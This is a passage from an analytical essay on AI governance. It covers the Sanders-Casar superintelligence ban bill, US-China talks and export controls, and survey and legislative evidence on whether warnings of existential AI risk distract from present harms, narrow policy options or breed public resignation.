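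An unwritten promise about who gives military orders does not limit what companies may build. Bessent said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, his government had taken steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Still, the talks weaken the argument that authoritarian countries would keep building AGI whatever anyone offered them, because nobody has yet made China a serious offer to stop together. Amodei himself welcomed the new channel for reporting incidents and wants more cooperation with China on safety, though he also wants to keep the export controls.

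Those controls could help or hinder an agreement. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips. If he is right, American companies have more time to slow down than they usually admit. But Amodei puts Chinese models only six to twelve months behind, and the gap in models matters more than the gap in chips if China can get enough computing power some other way. The controls may also make Chinese officials suspect that any American proposal for limits is meant to keep China in second place. They might accept only an agreement that restricts American data centres as visibly as Chinese ones.

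Some members of Congress already want a halt. Senator Sanders once proposed only remedies for life after AI arrived, but he now wants to prevent some AI from being built. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules, ban superintelligence outright, and seek international agreements against it. They define superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so their ban would also cover AGI.

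Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. To become law, it would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Neither looks likely while Trump opposes controls, though elections have removed larger obstacles.

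## Does urgent talk narrow political choice?

Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence because they took the warnings about it seriously, so urgent talk can add to the choices a legislature considers. The critics think it usually takes choices away. They think it may draw attention from the harms AI already does, reduce the policies under discussion to a few, and lead people to resign themselves to what they think is coming. Any of these effects could occur without the others. A legislature might discuss only extinction and still consider many ways of preventing it, and people might follow every debate closely but still feel resigned to the outcome.

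### Attention to present harms

In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. The editors assumed that future and present risks from AI compete for attention.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that assumption in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep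 the writing quality similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, or how large its impact would be.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of the immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study could easily be chance given the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from the immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen. In the third study, people in every group thought AI likelier to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

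One result points the other way. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That is too close to the threshold to ignore, but in the third study, where each participant rated all the statements about each kind of outcome instead of just one, ratings rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Hoes and Gilardi had also registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 effects were really zero, about three would still pass an uncorrected test by chance.

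In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentator who takes existential risk seriously wrote that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is right, because showing people five headlines can't reveal what years of headlines do. The control group had also lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT and extinction before the first study began, so its members had probably heard the warnings already. Participants could also rate two worries highly without choosing between them. A resident can worry about both flooding and burglary, but a council with one free evening has to discuss one of them first. The ethics scholars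 were complaining mostly about people who have to make that kind of choice, such as legislators, editors and funders. The experiments are good evidence that warnings of extinction don't make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or job losses, but they did not test how institutions spend their time.

The UK House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

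### The range of policies

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) provides the best evidence that options drop out of political debate. It analyses 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a United States Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

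Leach argues that senators took such ideas from the industry. The genie is a poor example of this, because Booker mentioned it at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third. She also says that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But although he had given up on a pause, he still supported strict rules. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body before developing the most advanced models.

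His remark is still a fair example of what the critics describe. A senator who predicts that a pause won't happen is partly predicting his own conduct, yet he spoke as if he were only an observer. But he did not get this attitude from people calling for a pause. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter that asked for one. Their warnings had brought the option to the subcommittee, whose chairman set it aside.

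Russell estimated AGI's cash value at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". The metaphor did not help his own cause, because it implies that investors have no choice, when they can refuse to invest. Leach chose her quotations as representative and did not count how often each idea came up, so her paper shows that senators and witnesses talked this way but not how many did.

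Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) go further in *AI going rogue?* and claim that the story of catastrophic AI is already "creating political lock-in effects". They point out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Commission later chose Bengio to chair a group working on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety.

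These examples show that people who warn about AI have had some influence. Lock-in would mean that their influence had closed off other policies or committed governments to something they could not easily undo. SB 1047 did neither, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 (Bareis and colleagues put the veto in August). Three months after von der Leyen's speech, European negotiators agreed on an AI Act that mostly governs present uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. In their last example, Bareis and colleagues say the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen campaigns for unrestrained technology, and Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

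Most of the paper is a review of 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI. The three researchers did not use this review to test the claim about lock-in. They found that almost none of the articles discussed the money, infrastructure or politics that AI depends on, and that they usually took its growing capabilities as given. That is good evidence of naturalizing in academic writing. But the review covers only articles listed in two databases, so it leaves out the manifestos, blogs and open letters in which campaigners make most of their demands. It also can't show whether officials read the articles or what they did afterward.

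The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of existential risk have helped create the idea of an arms race with China, and that this idea has led to "increasingly aggressive" export controls. It also argues that the warnings have reduced the debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

The claim has some support, since Amodei fears AGI and also wants to deny China advanced chips. But the American government introduced its first broad controls on such chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT and the pause letter, citing concerns about weapons and surveillance. Warnings about superintelligence may have helped officials justify later controls, but AI Now would need evidence from the people who drafted those controls to show this.

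The arms race is also an argument against slowing down, but most American voters do not seem to accept it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, who preferred rules on AI even if the country might lose its lead. In a Fox News poll two months earlier, eight in ten voters favoured careful development, and two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

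### What legislators passed

The legislative record since 2024 is mixed evidence for the claim that warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns. If the claim is true, legislators should have passed laws about catastrophe while laws about present harms stalled.

| Measure | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Catastrophe | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
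| California, SB 53 | Catastrophe | The governor signed it in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophe | The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU, duties on general-purpose models | Both | They began to apply in August 2025 |
| EU, duties on high-risk uses | Present harms | Legislators delayed them to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others |
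| Colorado, law on algorithmic discrimination | Present harms | It passed in May 2024, but legislators later delayed its start |
| Illinois, law on AI in employment | Present harms | It passed in 2024 and took effect in January 2026 |
| United States, Take It Down Act | Present harms | The president signed it in May 2025 |

The critics' best case comes from Europe. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models had to start assessing "systemic" risks on schedule in August 2025. The duties on high-risk uses, which cover decisions about jobs, credit and education, were due to begin a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program will therefore wait at least 16 months longer for this protection. The same law also bans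 AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so the EU did not neglect present harms altogether.

In California, the sequence was almost the reverse. In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed bills that required developers to publish summaries of their training data and to help people identify AI-generated media. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for both kinds of rule in their reply to the pause letter. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. In his stated reasoning, at least, concern about current uses of AI counted against a bill about catastrophe. Technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, which may have influenced his decision.

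None of this shows what caused what. ChatGPT made people worry about extinction, deepfakes and jobs at about the same time, so bills on all three could advance together without any of them helping the others. A law can also stall for practical reasons. European officials said the technical standards companies needed were late, and businesses in Colorado complained about the cost of complying. The effect of the warnings is the difference between what legislatures did and what they would have done without them. Suppose a legislature passes four laws on present harms one year and, after a year of talk about extinction, six the next. The warnings may have helped, or the legislature might have passed ten without them. Committee records and interviews with the staff who decided which bills to drop would be better evidence than a list of dates.

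The list does show one kind of narrowing, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act addresses whether anyone should build AGI. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. The RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois legislators took up the same subject in SB 315. Two earlier proposals, SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, came a little closer to the question of whether to build AGI. They would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York dropped that rule from the RAISE Act in the final negotiations with its governor.

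The surviving laws are based on the assumption that companies will keep developing AI, as the critics have noticed. But the critics are mistaken if they blame the warnings for this, because the people giving the warnings had mostly supported the stronger rules, which companies had opposed.

### Resignation

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, in which 67 per cent thought that "superhuman AI" would be developed and 23 per cent thought that something would prevent it. If expecting a technology made people resigned to it, few of that 67 per cent would have objected.

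In the poll, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Since 67 per cent expected superhuman AI, and the two figures add up to 131, at least 31 per cent of the sample must have both expected it and opposed building it under present conditions. Just under two thirds of respondents also supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe.

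The pollsters also tested what people knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 77 per cent expected superhuman AI, and 72 per cent wanted it never built or built only once it was safe. Among low scorers, the figures were 54 and 49 per cent. Expectation and opposition were both higher among people who knew more, but knowledge may not be the reason, because the high scorers were also older and better educated than average.

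The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, so these figures deserve some suspicion. Before answering, respondents read that companies intended to build superhuman AI and that critics warned of "extreme risks", though the description also mentioned enormous benefits. Bryson Gillette says the results show the "perceived inevitability" of advanced AI, but the pollsters asked respondents only for a forecast, not whether anyone could prevent advanced AI.

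Pollsters with less of a stake find similar opinions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts that share at 63 per cent, with 2 per cent saying it was advancing too slowly. By August 2026, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Euronews (2026) reports a British survey in which 66 per cent wanted tighter rules for AI companies.

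People are much less confident that they will get such rules. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 39 per cent of Americans in 2023, and 36 per cent in 2026, trusted the federal government to regulate AI properly. This is a kind of resignation, but about the government more than the technology. Trust also barely changed over three years of increasingly urgent warnings, and the three-point drop may be only sampling error.

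Whether people act would be a better sign of resignation than what they tell pollsters, since a resigned person might say they want a pause as readily as a hopeful one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see themselves in the story. They say concern grows more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction may well leave people passive, but not because people think the disaster is unavoidable, as the critics claim. People who cannot picture the disaster need a more vivid account of it, rather than the explanation of how to prevent it that would help fatalists.

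Experiments could separate these explanations, but the existing ones vary something else. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which researchers told three groups that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. An early date did little to make people worry about their jobs, and Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called their beliefs "stubborn". The result suggests that urgency alone affects the public less than campaigners and critics suppose. But every group given a date was told that the technology was coming, so the researchers could not compare the effects of presenting it as inevitable and presenting it as avoidable.

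A British experiment found a more worrying effect. ScienceBlog reports that researchers asked 1,202 people to imagine either that AI would destroy more jobs than it created or the reverse. Those who imagined the losses trusted democratic institutions less afterwards. In the same project's survey data, people who expected AI to destroy jobs also took less part in political discussion of technology. That looks like resignation, and it is the best experimental support the critics have. But the two scenarios differed only in how bad the future was, so the experiment didn't test the effect of telling people that the future can't be changed. People may have lost trust because they thought a decent government would have protected their jobs.

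No published experiment seems to have varied how inevitable AGI's arrival sounds while keeping its danger the same, which is the comparison needed to test the critics' charge directly.

Such an experiment would not be hard to design. One group would read that superintelligence is coming and could kill everyone. A second would read that companies are trying to build a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and that governments could stop them. A third would read that superintelligence will arrive, and could kill everyone, unless governments stop it. The researchers would check that all three groups were equally frightened, then invite them to sign a petition or write to a legislator, and repeat the invitation a month later. If the first group did less than the second, the critics would have good evidence that talk of inevitability makes people give up.

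The third group would help settle the argument about MIRI. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who call its warning fatalistic, should expect readers of the "unless" version to give up as easily as the first group, while MIRI should expect them to act like the second. With 1,600 people in each group, researchers would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference if 50 per cent of one group signed the petition and 45 per cent of another did. The three groups would total 4,800 people, as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study.
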